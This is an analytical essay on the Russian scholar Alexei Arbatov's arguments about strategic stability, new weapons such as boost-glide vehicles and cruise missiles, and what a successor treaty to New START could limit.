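# Alexei Arbatov on new military technologies, AI and the future of arms control

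## Arbatov, strategic stability and his warnings of 2015 to 2017

Alexei Arbatov (also spelled Alexey) is a Russian scholar of nuclear arms control. He heads the Center for International Security at IMEMO, a Moscow research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the academy elected him a full member in 2011. According to the biographical note to Arbatov and Ivanov's *Untangling the Knot of Strategic Arms Control*, he belonged to the Soviet delegation that negotiated START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty. He sat in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, from 1994 to 2003 and was deputy chairman of its defence committee.

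Since 2015, Arbatov has mainly argued that new weapons, many of them non-nuclear, make nuclear war between Russia and the United States more likely when no treaty restrains them, and that negotiators could restrain most of them with methods that have worked before. Only a small part of this work concerns artificial intelligence. His writings from 2015 to 2017 deal with missiles, satellites and radars.

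### Deterrence and the reward for striking first

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Arbatov recounted in *The Hidden Side of the U.S.-Russian Strategic Confrontation* (2016) that through the 1940s and 1950s American planners meant to use atomic weapons to defeat an enemy, and that they put deterrence first only once Soviet weapons could reach the United States. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said deterrence required the ability to absorb a surprise first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. He admitted in the same speech that the Soviet Union had this ability too.

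A counterforce strike threatens the arrangement. It is an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces and command posts to prevent or weaken retaliation. A government that fears such a strike can plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. That saves the missiles from destruction, but the government must decide from a few minutes of data, which may be wrong.

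The temptation to launch a counterforce strike depends a good deal on the numbers of missiles and warheads. Suppose two hypothetical countries each have 100 missiles, all in silos whose positions the other side knows. Each missile carries ten warheads that can fly to separate targets, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). If two warheads aimed at a silo have a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, the country that shoots first needs 200 warheads, or 20 of its missiles, to target all 100 silos, and it destroys about 90 of them. The attacker then has 800 of its original 1,000 warheads left and the victim has about 100, a good part of which missile defences might stop. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, so in a crisis even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike first.

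If both countries instead have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker using two warheads per silo can cover only 500 silos, and must fire everything to do it. The strike destroys about 450 missiles, leaving the other side with 550 and the attacker with none. If the missiles are on submarines at sea or on moving trucks, the attacker also does not know where to aim. Striking first no longer brings an advantage, though neither side has given up any warheads.

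In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union turned this reasoning into a programme for negotiators. Their joint statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) committed them to seek agreements that remove incentives for a nuclear first strike by putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, giving priority to weapons that can survive an attack, and agreeing on the relationship between offensive and defensive arms. The statement does not explicitly define strategic stability, but Arbatov (2021), in *Идеи академика А.Д. Сахарова и стратегическая стабильность*, an essay on the physicist Andrei Sakharov's ideas, takes it to mean a strategic relationship that removes the incentives for a nuclear first strike. He calls this a legal norm, which overstates the status of a political declaration, but he has a good case that it shaped START I and the agreements after it.

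The main agreements from 1972 to 2010 were these. Those of the 1970s rested on parity, or equal numbers.

| Year | Agreement | What it covered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Defences against strategic missiles | The United States left in 2002 |
| 1972 | SALT I | Missile launchers, but not warhead numbers | Expired in 1977 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Strategic missiles and bombers | Never entered into force |
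| 1987 | INF Treaty | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Strategic cuts, including half of the Soviet heavy missiles | Expired in 2009 |
| 1993 | START II | Elimination of land-based missiles with MIRVs | Never entered into force |
| 1997 | START III framework | Further strategic cuts | Negotiators never finished it |
| 2002 | SORT | Deployed warheads, without agreed counting rules or verification | New START replaced it |
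| 2010 | New START | 1,550 counted strategic warheads on each side | Expired in February 2026 |

Counting rules set how many warheads each missile or bomber is deemed to carry, which can be far fewer than it actually carries. New START counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, so each side could actually deploy around 2,000 warheads, by Arbatov's estimate in *An Unnoticed Crisis* (2015).

In the 2016 article, Arbatov argued that Soviet and Russian leaders accepted the principles of 1990 as guidance for arms control but never for their own war plans or weapons programmes. Russian officers did not doubt the value of being able to hit the opponent's missiles, and they gave up such weapons grudgingly when political leaders wanted a treaty. American war plans also targeted the opponent's forces. McNamara's last plan, of 1967, listed 10,000 targets and put Soviet forces ahead of cities. But Congress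 and civilian strategists fought over what this implied, a debate that did not take place in Moscow.

Russia's president, defence minister and head of the General Staff each hold a nuclear briefcase. As a Duma member, Arbatov submitted a draft law that would have made the president the sole holder, with the prime minister and the speakers of parliament as successors, but the rest of the Duma and the executive refused to promote it. His account of Russian planning is partly an insider's testimony, and outsiders cannot check much of it because operational plans are secret. If he is right, concern for stability reached Russian military policy mainly through treaty negotiations, so halting them would do more harm than the absence of treaty limits alone suggests.

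### 2015: the "end of history" for arms control

That halt had come by the middle of 2015. Arbatov saw progress only in the talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States had abandoned the ABM Treaty, had not ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests, and accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, while Russian officials openly questioned whether that treaty was worth keeping. The Nunn-Lugar programme, through which Americans helped dismantle Russian weapons, had ended in 2013. None of the seven other nuclear-armed states wanted limits on its own arsenal. Arbatov conceded that arms control had stalled before, but said that the channels of negotiation had never all been blocked at once.

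Arbatov traced the political cause of the crisis to an earlier success in reducing the fear of nuclear war. That fear had kept arms control at the top of the agenda during the Cold War, and the effort faded with it. Officials under George W. Bush called treaties a Cold War legacy that partners did not need. Yet in the first decade of the century the United States and Russia still held almost 10,000 warheads, most of them for use against each other and each other's allies. When relations broke down, they still had these weapons but had lost the habit of negotiating. Arbatov insisted that the war in Ukraine had aggravated the crisis but not caused it, so peace there would not end it. He also criticized his own side, writing that people in Russia now often described past agreements as close to treason.

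The technical causes went back to a bargain of the late 1960s. Soviet and American negotiators had agreed to disregard other countries' arsenals and their own tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, and to restrict missile defences severely. Long-range conventional missiles did not yet exist. By 2015 the whole bargain had broken down. Washington wanted the next treaty to cover tactical weapons. Moscow wanted about 200 American bombs removed from Europe before it would agree to that, and wanted the other nuclear powers to join the negotiations. The United States refused any limit on missile defence and led the development of precise conventional missiles, which Russia was trying to match.

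Arbatov disagreed with his own government about those missiles. President Putin had warned that they might make a disarming first strike tempting. Arbatov thought the danger was grossly exaggerated and compared the warning to the Soviet response to "Star Wars", Ronald Reagan's plan for space-based missile defence. Moscow had spent heavily to counter that system, which was never deployed.

Arbatov proposed negotiating on missile defence, conventional precision weapons, tactical nuclear arms and the other nuclear powers on separate tracks. Negotiators in the 1980s had broken a deadlock this way, by separating intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and space weapons. He thought the United States and Russia should keep New START and the INF Treaty, then go down to about 1,000 deployed strategic warheads each. They should also promise never to use nuclear weapons first and lower the alert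 levels of their forces in a way the other side could verify.

The weakness here is political. In 2013 Barack Obama had proposed cutting to roughly 1,000 warheads, and Moscow had rejected the idea. Russian doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence, which is incompatible with no first use. Arbatov wrote that all the technical problems could be solved if politicians were willing, but he offered few ideas for persuading them.

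One of Arbatov's supporting arguments is weaker than he allowed. He held that disarmament by the two big powers slows the spread of nuclear weapons, and pointed out that six or seven states acquired them in forty years of Cold War but only two or three in the quarter century after. The counts vary because India tested a device in 1974 but declared itself armed only in 1998. The rate of spread falls by more than half if India is counted in the Cold War, but by only a fifth if it is counted afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that disarmament caused the slowdown.

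### 2017: how a conventional war could turn nuclear

Two years later Arbatov examined the conventional threat in detail with Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, and the analyst Petr Topychkanov. Their chapter, published by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017), is about entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or command systems, which can make a conventional or cyber attack look like the start of a nuclear one. They wrote that most Russian strategists assume a nuclear war would start only if leaders rationally decided to start one. The three thought it was more likely to grow out of a chain of military moves, each seen as defensive by the side that made it.

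Russian military theory made this worse. Planners expected an "air-space war", in which NATO would bombard Russia with conventional weapons for days or weeks, as it had Yugoslavia in 1999. About a fifth of Russia's arms programme to 2020 went on defences against it. Because no defence could stop everything, Russian experts widely accepted that a limited nuclear strike might be needed to make NATO stop.

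Suppose, then, that fighting breaks out in the Baltic or the Arctic.

- **Submarines in port.** NATO bombs a naval base to sink the warships there. Russia keeps its missile submarines at the same bases, and its strategic bombers at the same airfields as ordinary aircraft, for reasons of cost and administration. The raid destroys nuclear forces by accident, and Moscow may take it for the start of a counterforce strike.
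- **Bombers in flight.** Many Russian bombers are dual-use systems, able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Some would fly conventional missions while others patrolled with nuclear weapons to avoid destruction on the ground. A NATO pilot could shoot down the wrong one.
- **Satellites and radars.** Russia depends on launch on warning more than the United States does, because so much of its force consists of silo missiles with many warheads. Satellites give the first alarm and ground radars confirm it. Both sides would regard communication satellites as fair game, and some of these share high orbits with early-warning satellites, so an attack could easily destroy a few of the wrong kind. Moscow might read the loss as the prelude to a disarming strike and begin the launch sequence. The missiles would probably stay in their silos until radars confirmed an attack, or until someone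 destroyed the radars.

Boost-glide weapons would remove part of that last safeguard. A rocket lifts the weapon, which then glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at hypersonic speed. Radars detect an ordinary ballistic missile ten to fifteen minutes before impact, but a glider perhaps only three or four minutes before, too late to launch a response. Russia would have to rely on satellite data alone to decide whether to launch. The authors thought that a nuclear war started by a false satellite alarm was probably the biggest danger of these weapons.

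They worried less about cyber attacks. They judged that the systems that command strategic forces are isolated and in all probability safe, though secrecy kept them from giving specifics. The radio links to early-warning satellites are more exposed, and an intruder who used them to fake a missile attack could set off a war. They thought terrorists or a rogue state were more likely to try this than a great power.

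Arbatov and his co-authors feared a nuclear response that would begin small. Moscow might answer a supposed counterforce attack with a limited strike, or hit American naval and air forces before such an attack began, hoping that Washington would reply with equal restraint. They saw no good reason to count on that restraint.

The attack that Moscow feared most, a cruise missile strike on its strategic forces, would probably fail. The three Carnegie Moscow Center authors cited Russian calculations for Tatishchevo, a missile field with about 90 silos. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying one silo, an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles that typically land within 5 metres of the target, or 35 if the error is 8 metres. At the larger error, destroying the whole field would take 3,150 missiles, about half the Tomahawk cruise missiles that the United States might deploy by 2020, and many other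 fields were out of range. Subsonic missiles would also take two hours or more to arrive, leaving Russia time to retaliate. A Russian deputy prime minister had nonetheless claimed that such a strike could destroy 90 per cent of the country's strategic forces. The authors considered the fear itself dangerous, because the more Moscow doubts that its forces will survive, the more likely it is to escalate.

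They proposed counting intercontinental boost-glide weapons under the follow-on treaty to New START, whatever warhead they carried, and giving notice before massing ships and aircraft within cruise-missile range. They also wanted limits on testing weapons built to destroy satellites. Even a narrow agreement would protect early-warning satellites, because they fly so high that probably only purpose-built weapons can reach them.

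### Chinese and American views

The Russian chapter also appeared in the Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017), alongside a Chinese chapter by Tong Zhao and Li Bin and an American one by James Acton. Zhao and Li agreed that the risks were real and growing, but rated them somewhat lower than many foreign experts do. They thought a hasty Chinese launch unlikely because China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and its top leaders decide collectively. Their reasoning offers little reassurance about Russia, which has made no such promise and plans to launch on warning.

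Zhao and Li worried more about cyber attacks than their Russian counterparts did. They argued that a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis cannot quickly tell espionage from sabotage, and may assume the worst. Acton found the difference between the two chapters hard to explain, and added that nobody outside knew whether the Russian government and military shared the calmer view. Some of the Chinese experts whom Zhao and Li interviewed objected that fears about cyber escalation rest on deduction, and that real cyber attacks have very rarely led to escalation. Most of the Russian scenarios are also careful deductions, drawn from where forces are based and how warning systems work, and there is no record of a war between nuclear superpowers to test them against.

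Acton accepted the danger and called the Russian proposals a good starting point, but expected less from treaties. Washington had long objected that a ban on anti-satellite weapons could not be verified, so Acton suggested narrower measures to protect satellites in the highest orbits. Meanwhile, each government could weigh the risk of accidental escalation when it bought weapons and drew up war plans, which it could do secretly and without waiting for the others.

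## 2019: why he expects new weapons to rebound on their makers

The nuclear balance in 2019 looked safer than it had for decades, judged by the standards that Moscow and Washington agreed in 1990. Arbatov listed the changes in his March 2019 essay *Nuclear Deterrence*. The treaties since START I had cut permitted strategic warheads about sixfold. There were now two warheads for each missile or bomber, down from five. Weapons likely to survive an attack now made up 60 to 70 per cent of the two arsenals, up from 30 to 40 per cent.

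Arbatov also cited models of a nuclear exchange in which the attacker destroys at most half of the other side's weapons and uses 20 per cent more weapons than it destroys. If each side began with 1,500 warheads, the attacker would fire 900 to destroy 750, leaving it with 600 against the other side's 750.

Yet Arbatov thought nuclear war was more likely than it had been in the late 1980s, partly because of deterrence itself. A nuclear threat works only if a government has weapons, targets and plans ready for use, so preparing to prevent a war looks much like preparing to fight one. Without negotiations, he argued, deterrence feeds an endless arms race.

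Official statements did little to clarify Russia's intentions. In October 2018 President Putin said that Russia had no provision for a preventive strike and would launch on warning of an attack. Arbatov pointed out that this amounted to a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which contradicted Russia's written military doctrine and could hardly apply to tactical weapons. The United States also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first.

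### McNamara's "mad momentum"

The rest of his explanation concerns technology. That summer Arbatov published *Mad Momentum Redux?* (2019) in the journal *Survival*. He later revised it for Arbatov and Miller's *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The revised text includes events as late as 2021, so some of its details are newer than the original.

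The title comes from a 1967 speech by Robert McNamara. He spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, meaning that once a weapon works well, pressure builds from many directions to buy more than is prudent. He also described an action-reaction process, in which each side arms against what the other has or might build. He admitted that the United States would have built a smaller force if it had known more about Soviet plans.

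Arbatov uses the ideas of momentum and of action and reaction without separating them, though several of his cases depend mainly on one. Momentum comes from a country's own armed services and the industry that supplies them, and it can continue even if an enemy does little. Action and reaction involves two countries responding to each other.

### Three boundaries and the end of the INF Treaty

Cold War arms control relied on dividing weapons into categories. Negotiators limited nuclear missiles but not conventional ones, covered defences in their own treaty, and treated intercontinental forces separately from regional weapons. Arbatov argues that technology is erasing all three distinctions.

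Long-range cruise missiles blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. A Russian ship can fire the Kalibr missile with either kind of warhead, and the country under attack cannot tell which until it explodes. Conventional versions can also threaten a nuclear force. Missile silos may be too well protected for them to destroy, but Arbatov points out that Russia's early-warning radars, its bombers on airfields and the light shelters of its mobile missiles are vulnerable.

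The line between offence and defence has faded partly because American missile defence bases in Romania and Poland use launchers that, to Moscow, look the same as the Mk-41. American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the Mk-41, so Russian officials could present the bases as offensive and as a breach of the INF Treaty. The interceptors can also be adapted for use against satellites, as the United States did in a 2008 test.

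Medium-range missiles are an example of the third boundary breaking down. The INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles that any other country could build. Russian officials complained about this because states in Asia had such missiles within reach of Russian territory, and in 2018 Washington made the same complaint about China. The United States also accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia countered by citing US launchers in Romania and Poland. Both governments withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to *The Deep Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control and Disarmament* (2019).

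Arbatov believed that inspections of the Russian missile bases and the American launchers could remove both sides' suspicions. Putin offered something similar in October 2020, more than a year after the treaty had ended. Arbatov commented that "too little, too late" is a plague of arms control.

He expected the loss to affect launch on warning most. Missiles fired from Europe would reach Russia too quickly for Moscow to detect them, decide and respond. Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon launch on warning and adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strike.

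### Four decisions that backfired

Arbatov argues from history that the country that pulls ahead often ends up less secure, because its rival catches up. His American example from the Cold War is the MIRV. The United States began work on MIRVs in the mid-1960s to overcome any large missile defence that the Soviet Union might build. Talks that opened in 1969 made such a defence unlikely, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 ruled it out. The United States deployed MIRVs anyway, on land missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, and gained a large lead in warheads. The Soviet Union answered with MIRVs on three types of land missile and one type of submarine missile. By the late 1970s Americans feared for their silos, and the panic over this "window of vulnerability" helped to block SALT II.

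Arbatov is a little hard on the Americans here. The first MIRVs entered service two years before the ABM Treaty was signed, when the talks could still have failed. His criticism applies better to the years after 1972, when deployment continued even though the original reason for it had gone.

The Soviet Union made its own mistake with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. Deployment began in 1976, officially to replace older missiles. By 1987 the Soviet Union had deployed 405 of a planned 650, with 1,215 warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to respond by deploying 572 American missiles in Europe: 108 Pershing-2 ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. Soviet diplomats timidly suggested limiting the SS-20 to prevent this, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff refused.

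Moscow was worse off once the American missiles began to arrive in 1983. The Pershing-2 could destroy underground command centres after a seven-minute flight, while the SS-20 posed no such threat to Washington. To remove the American missiles, Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty and gave up 1,846 missiles, about 1,000 more than the United States did. No other case fits the thesis so well, because the Soviet Union provoked a reply that was worse for it than the original problem and then had to scrap the SS-20.

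Conventional cruise missiles took much longer to rebound on the United States, which developed long-range cruise missiles from the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union followed in the early 1980s, but its missiles were accurate enough only for nuclear warheads. Russia had begun to mass-produce accurate conventional versions by 2010, increased their number thirtyfold by 2018 and used them in Syria. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon officially expressed concern about non-nuclear strategic attacks for the first time.

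Putin had warned of the same danger, a disarming conventional strike, in 2014 and 2015, but Arbatov observed that Moscow largely stopped raising it once Russia had such missiles itself. Moscow and Washington had also swapped positions on missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defence was moral and offence immoral. Within two years Moscow had accepted McNamara's view that missile defence was destabilizing, and in the 1980s Washington adopted Kosygin's.

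The last case is the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which Washington justified by citing the missile threat from rogue states. Eighteen years later the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and planned to have 64 by 2023. The treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed 100, though only in North Dakota. Arbatov concludes that minor amendments would have permitted everything the United States later built. Withdrawal gave Moscow its main objection to further strategic talks and a reason for the new weapons that Putin announced in 2018.

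The interceptor numbers support him, but the legal problem was bigger than he suggests. The treaty barred each side from defending its whole territory, and the American system is meant to protect the whole country. An amendment would have had to change this central rule as well as the location of a base. Russia might have accepted that in exchange for a firm ceiling, but Arbatov offers no evidence that it would have.

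### Hypersonic gliders and the missing confirmation

Arbatov expects boost-glide weapons to cause the next rebound, which would harm Russia. He and his co-authors had already warned in the Carnegie Moscow Center chapter that radars would detect a glider too late to confirm an attack.

The later essay contrasted this with the procedure Putin described in 2018, in which Russia fires only after its warning system has detected a launch, tracked the missile and calculated where the warhead will land. Satellites detect a glider's rocket 60 to 90 seconds after launch, as they would any large missile. But the glider then flies at an altitude of 50 to 60 kilometres, largely below the radar beams, and can change course. The defender loses track of it until three to four minutes before impact and cannot predict its target.

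Arbatov also gave figures for Russia's greater dependence on launch on warning. About half of its strategic warheads are on silo missiles, compared with about a quarter of America's.

Russia nevertheless began to deploy its own glider, the Avangard, in 2019. Arbatov wrote that Moscow had initiated the hypersonic arms race, although by his account the United States had seemed to lead in tests in 2010 and 2011. He also doubted that Russia needed the weapon, which Moscow presented as a way through American missile defences. He saw no prospect of a defence that could stop 1,500 ordinary warheads, or even the few hundred that might survive a first strike.

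If gliders became central to the arms race, Moscow would have three options, none of them comfortable:

- It could give up launch on warning and keep its full power to retaliate by moving many more warheads onto trucks, submarines and aircraft. The cost would be enormous.
- It could keep launch on warning and act on satellite data alone, despite decades of false alarms and the risk that an enemy had interfered with the satellites.
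- It could decide that a smaller retaliation was enough to deter, rely on mobile and submarine missiles, and gradually retire the silos.

Arbatov thought the third option was the rational one. It would save money, and it resembled a programme that a Russian commission of officers and civilians had worked out in 1998. But he expected Moscow to choose one of the other two options or a mixture of them.

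Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a weapon based on an experimental American glider to see whether it could be tracked between launch and arrival. They confirmed that the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider from radar until it is within a few hundred kilometres. But friction with the air heats the glider until it glows strongly in the infrared. They calculated that older American warning satellites could follow a typical glider for about three quarters of its maximum range, and newer ones for almost the entire glide.

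In *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, Candler and Leyva (2022) found that the glow was much weaker. They showed that Tracy and Wright's heating figures implied a glider tilted too little to stay in level flight. At the correct angle, its upper side, which satellites see, turns away from the airflow and stays cooler. In the band that the older satellites use, Candler and Leyva calculated about 3 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of brightness in one direction), against Tracy and Wright's 43. The older satellites need about 20. For the newer satellites' wider band, the pair calculated 22, still well above the estimated threshold of 6. In a 2023 response, Tracy and Wright welcomed the new data but noted unresolved differences from another analysis of the same glider.

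Both teams therefore expect modern American satellites to detect a glider in flight. That weakens Arbatov's argument for the United States, though he had acknowledged that new sensors might one day solve the problem. Satellite detection still does not restore the radar confirmation that American launch procedures depend on. In *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024) worked out what a Russian attack on the missile silos at Minot, North Dakota, would look like from the American side. They chose the best case for the defender, a route that passes almost directly over the American radar at Thule in Greenland.

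| Event | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 minute after launch | 1 minute after launch |
| Radar at Thule detects the weapon | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Last moment to order a launch | 23 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Impact at Minot | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

The president must give the order at least nine minutes before impact for all the missiles to launch in time, so Arbatov's three to four minutes would be far too late. Even the best case leaves almost no time to think.

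Fetter and his co-authors, one of whom works at Arbatov's centre, still consider much of the alarm unwarranted. An attacker would need hundreds of gliders to threaten the 400 American silos. Washington could also confirm an attack with a second kind of satellite signal, from the glider itself, instead of radar. An existing ballistic missile on a low, flat path would arrive two to four minutes sooner than a glider. Because gliders can fly under American interceptors, they make a country surer that it can retaliate, which should strengthen deterrence.

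None of this work models the case that worried Arbatov most, an American attack on Russian silos as Russian sensors would see it. Fetter and colleagues add that outsiders do not know whether Moscow requires radar confirmation before it launches. The condition of Russia's warning satellites is also uncertain. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reported analyst Pavel Podvig's estimate that only one of six was still working. According to *Early warning*, a reference page on Russian forces, four may have been operational in January 2026, but reliable detection would probably require ten. If so, Arbatov's second option, acting on satellite data alone, is even riskier than he suggested.

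The American threat to Russian silos was also still hypothetical when Fetter and his co-authors wrote. In May 2024, more than four years after Avangard entered service, the United States had no operational hypersonic weapons. Those it was developing were conventional, with short or medium ranges. They could matter a great deal if the United States put them in Europe, which the end of the INF Treaty permits.

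### Do new weapons usually rebound?

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the action-reaction account in 1974. He compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States built too much because it kept overestimating its rival.

Some of Arbatov's own figures are also hard to explain by action and reaction alone. The American stockpile peaked at about 34,600 warheads around 1965 and fell to 24,700 by the end of the 1980s, while the Soviet stockpile kept rising, to 46,100 by the highest estimate. If each side had simply matched the other, the American total should have risen too. But the number of strategic warheads grew about fivefold in the 1970s and 1980s, so action and reaction may explain the race in long-range weapons better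 than they explain the arsenals as a whole.

Arbatov also chose cases that ended badly. Submarine-launched missiles also spread from one superpower to the other, but he agrees that they made war less likely because they could survive a first strike. A rival catching up does harm mainly when the weapon is good at destroying the other side's forces, so his thesis applies to fewer weapons than his title implies.

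How long a lead lasts matters as much as whether the other side eventually catches up. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and the lead in thermonuclear tests less than ten months. The lead in conventional cruise missiles lasted about thirty years, during which the United States used them in several wars. A defence minister offered a thirty-year advantage would probably take it, even knowing that the other side would catch up. Arbatov's cases provide no way to predict how long a new weapon's lead will last.

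Arbatov concludes that the crisis is rooted in political elites who inherited arms control "for free" and never learned what life was like without it, rather than in the complexity of weapons or the disorder of world politics. The cases support this better than they support any law of technology. American leaders chose to keep deploying MIRVs after 1972, Soviet marshals overruled the diplomats on the SS-20, and George W. Bush chose to leave the ABM Treaty. Technology made each choice tempting, but other leaders could have decided differently. This is also why Arbatov could describe such a dangerous arms race and still think a follow-on treaty possible within five years. He noted that negotiators finished New START in one year once both presidents wanted it.

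## 2019 to 2021: which new weapons he thinks a treaty can limit

Less than three months after the INF Treaty ended, Arbatov (2019) published *A New Era of Arms Control*, a reply to people who thought the world could do without such treaties. He divided them into two groups. "Nuclear revanchists" believe that arsenals have shrunk so far that nuclear war would no longer be a worldwide catastrophe. They think a country could win such a war, or use a few nuclear weapons alongside its conventional forces without setting off a full exchange. "Nuclear revisionists" think that treaties with numerical limits have become obsolete, because there are now more nuclear powers and too many new kinds of weapon.

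Arbatov thought the revisionists did more harm. He thought their advice would appeal to leaders with no experience of an arms race, because it spared them exhausting negotiations and quarrels with their own ministries and arms industries.

### The case against numerical limits

Andrey Kortunov, who headed the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow, set out the revisionist view in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Withdrawal From the INF Treaty* (2018). He expected talks between two countries to give way to talks among several, because Washington was increasingly worried about China. He also expected informal arrangements to replace ratified treaties, because treaties had become almost impossible to ratify and any party could leave one after a few formalities. Negotiators would care less about the number of weapons than about their qualities, such as the use of artificial intelligence.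 Kortunov admitted that the new arrangements might not last longer than the old ones.

Kortunov soon qualified part of this. In *Is There Life After Arms Control Death?* (2019), he wrote that a verifiable multilateral system would probably take decades to build, and asked whether the world could wait that long. But he still thought the race in numbers was nearly over and the race in technology had just begun, and that codes of conduct might do more than treaties to restrain it.

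Sergei Karaganov and Dmitry Suslov, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, went further in a report that followed a meeting of experts at the Russian Foreign Ministry. In their English summary, *The New Understanding and Ways to Strengthen Multilateral Strategic Stability* (2019), they argued that nobody can decide which weapons to count under a treaty with equal ceilings, or compare the totals, once conventional missiles, missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and cyber weapons can all cause strategic damage. They also saw little need for equal numbers, because Russia's newest weapons would guarantee its ability to retaliate for ten to fifteen years whatever the United States built. They thought talks would probably fail and leave both sides more hostile. Suslov (2020), in *S – Strategic Stability*, called further limits of the traditional kind "technically impossible and militarily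 pointless".

The PIR Center's *Russia's views on strategic stability* criticizes Karaganov and Suslov for implying that stability will emerge by itself. That is unfair, since they proposed permanent links between the armed forces, exchanges of information about weapons and doctrine, and rules of behaviour for cyberspace, space and regional conflicts. They also wanted to extend New START as a stopgap. But their position is not entirely consistent. They suggested limiting how many precision and medium-range missiles each side may deploy within a certain distance of the other's borders, which would require defining, counting and inspecting those missiles, the work they had called impossible.

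Arbatov answered them point by point in *Arms and Diplomacy* (2020), in the *Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences*. He argued that negotiators had faced harder problems before. When MIRVs appeared, arms control seemed doomed because satellites could detect missile silos but not count the warheads on the missiles inside. START I solved the problem by letting inspectors look at the warheads and requiring the two sides to exchange flight-test data.

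The example is a good one, but the reductions took a long time. START I came two decades after the first MIRVs, and by Arbatov's own account, warhead numbers returned to roughly their earlier level only under the 2010 treaty.

Arbatov also rejected the idea that technology now moves too fast for diplomats. Russia's boost-glide and underwater weapons go back to Soviet projects of the 1980s, and American engineers had worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1960s. He wrote that governments that hold no talks for ten years should not be surprised when new weapons escape control. His argument is convincing for missiles, which take decades to develop, but his list of slow-moving technologies does not include artificial intelligence.

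Karaganov and Suslov had also warned that better satellites were turning mobile missiles into targets. Arbatov replied that a reconnaissance satellite in low orbit takes more than ten hours to return to the same area. The usual three or four satellites could not find Russia's 170 mobile missiles at the same time, and a sudden increase in the number of satellites would itself be a warning of an attack. But a country could build a large fleet of satellites gradually, in peacetime and for other purposes. The vulnerability of mobile missiles matters to Arbatov's wider case because he wanted Russia to rely more on them and less on silos.

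Arbatov thought the world had already tried informal dialogue. Governments had discussed strategic stability for ten years without negotiating limits on weapons, and the treaties had kept collapsing. His opponents could answer that treaties had done no better in those years. Either method would probably have failed with hostile governments that had little interest in agreement.

### What the follow-on treaty would count

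Arbatov did not claim that a treaty could deal with everything. He sorted the new weapons by what inspectors could check.

| Weapon | His proposal | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air-launched cruise missiles with ranges over 600 km | Count them under the warhead ceiling | START I and START II had rules for this, and inspectors can visit airfields |
| Boost-glide weapons | Count each as a ballistic missile with its warhead | Ballistic missile stages launch them, and Russia accepted this for Avangard |
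| Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile of intercontinental range | Ban or cap it | The INF Treaty's inspection methods suit ground-launched missiles |
| Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead | Cap it, or cancel it in return for a concession | Inspectors could check it like a submarine-launched ballistic missile |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | Give notice when many ships or submarines carrying them leave port unexpectedly | Ships move, and their launchers also fire other missiles |
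| Anti-satellite weapons | Ban tests against real targets in space | Nobody yet knows how to ban the weapons themselves |
| Cyber weapons | Promise not to attack each other's strategic command systems | Nobody can verify a limit |

The measure for ships is weaker than it sounds, because a navy would least want to give notice in a crisis, when the other side most needs it. However, the two countries have relied on trust at sea before. Alongside START I, each promised to keep no more than 880 nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. They had no means of checking, but Arbatov says neither broke the promise.

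The test ban would help to protect early-warning satellites by making it harder to develop weapons that can reach their high orbits.

The revised *Mad Momentum Redux?*, in Miller and Arbatov's volume, contains the fullest version of his treaty design. A single ceiling would cover the warheads on ballistic missiles, the bombs and long-range missiles on bombers, and the new intercontinental weapons. A conventional missile would count the same as a nuclear one, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Every glider or underwater drone a country deployed would take up room under the ceiling that could have gone to an ordinary nuclear missile. Arbatov expected this to restrain the new weapons indirectly, since the generals would have to give up proven weapons to get them.

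The most important change concerns bombers, which can carry up to 20 weapons each. Arbatov wanted to count each bomber's real load instead of counting it as one warhead. He estimated that this would force a cut of at least 30 per cent in the warheads on land- and sea-based missiles, even if the ceiling stayed at 1,550.

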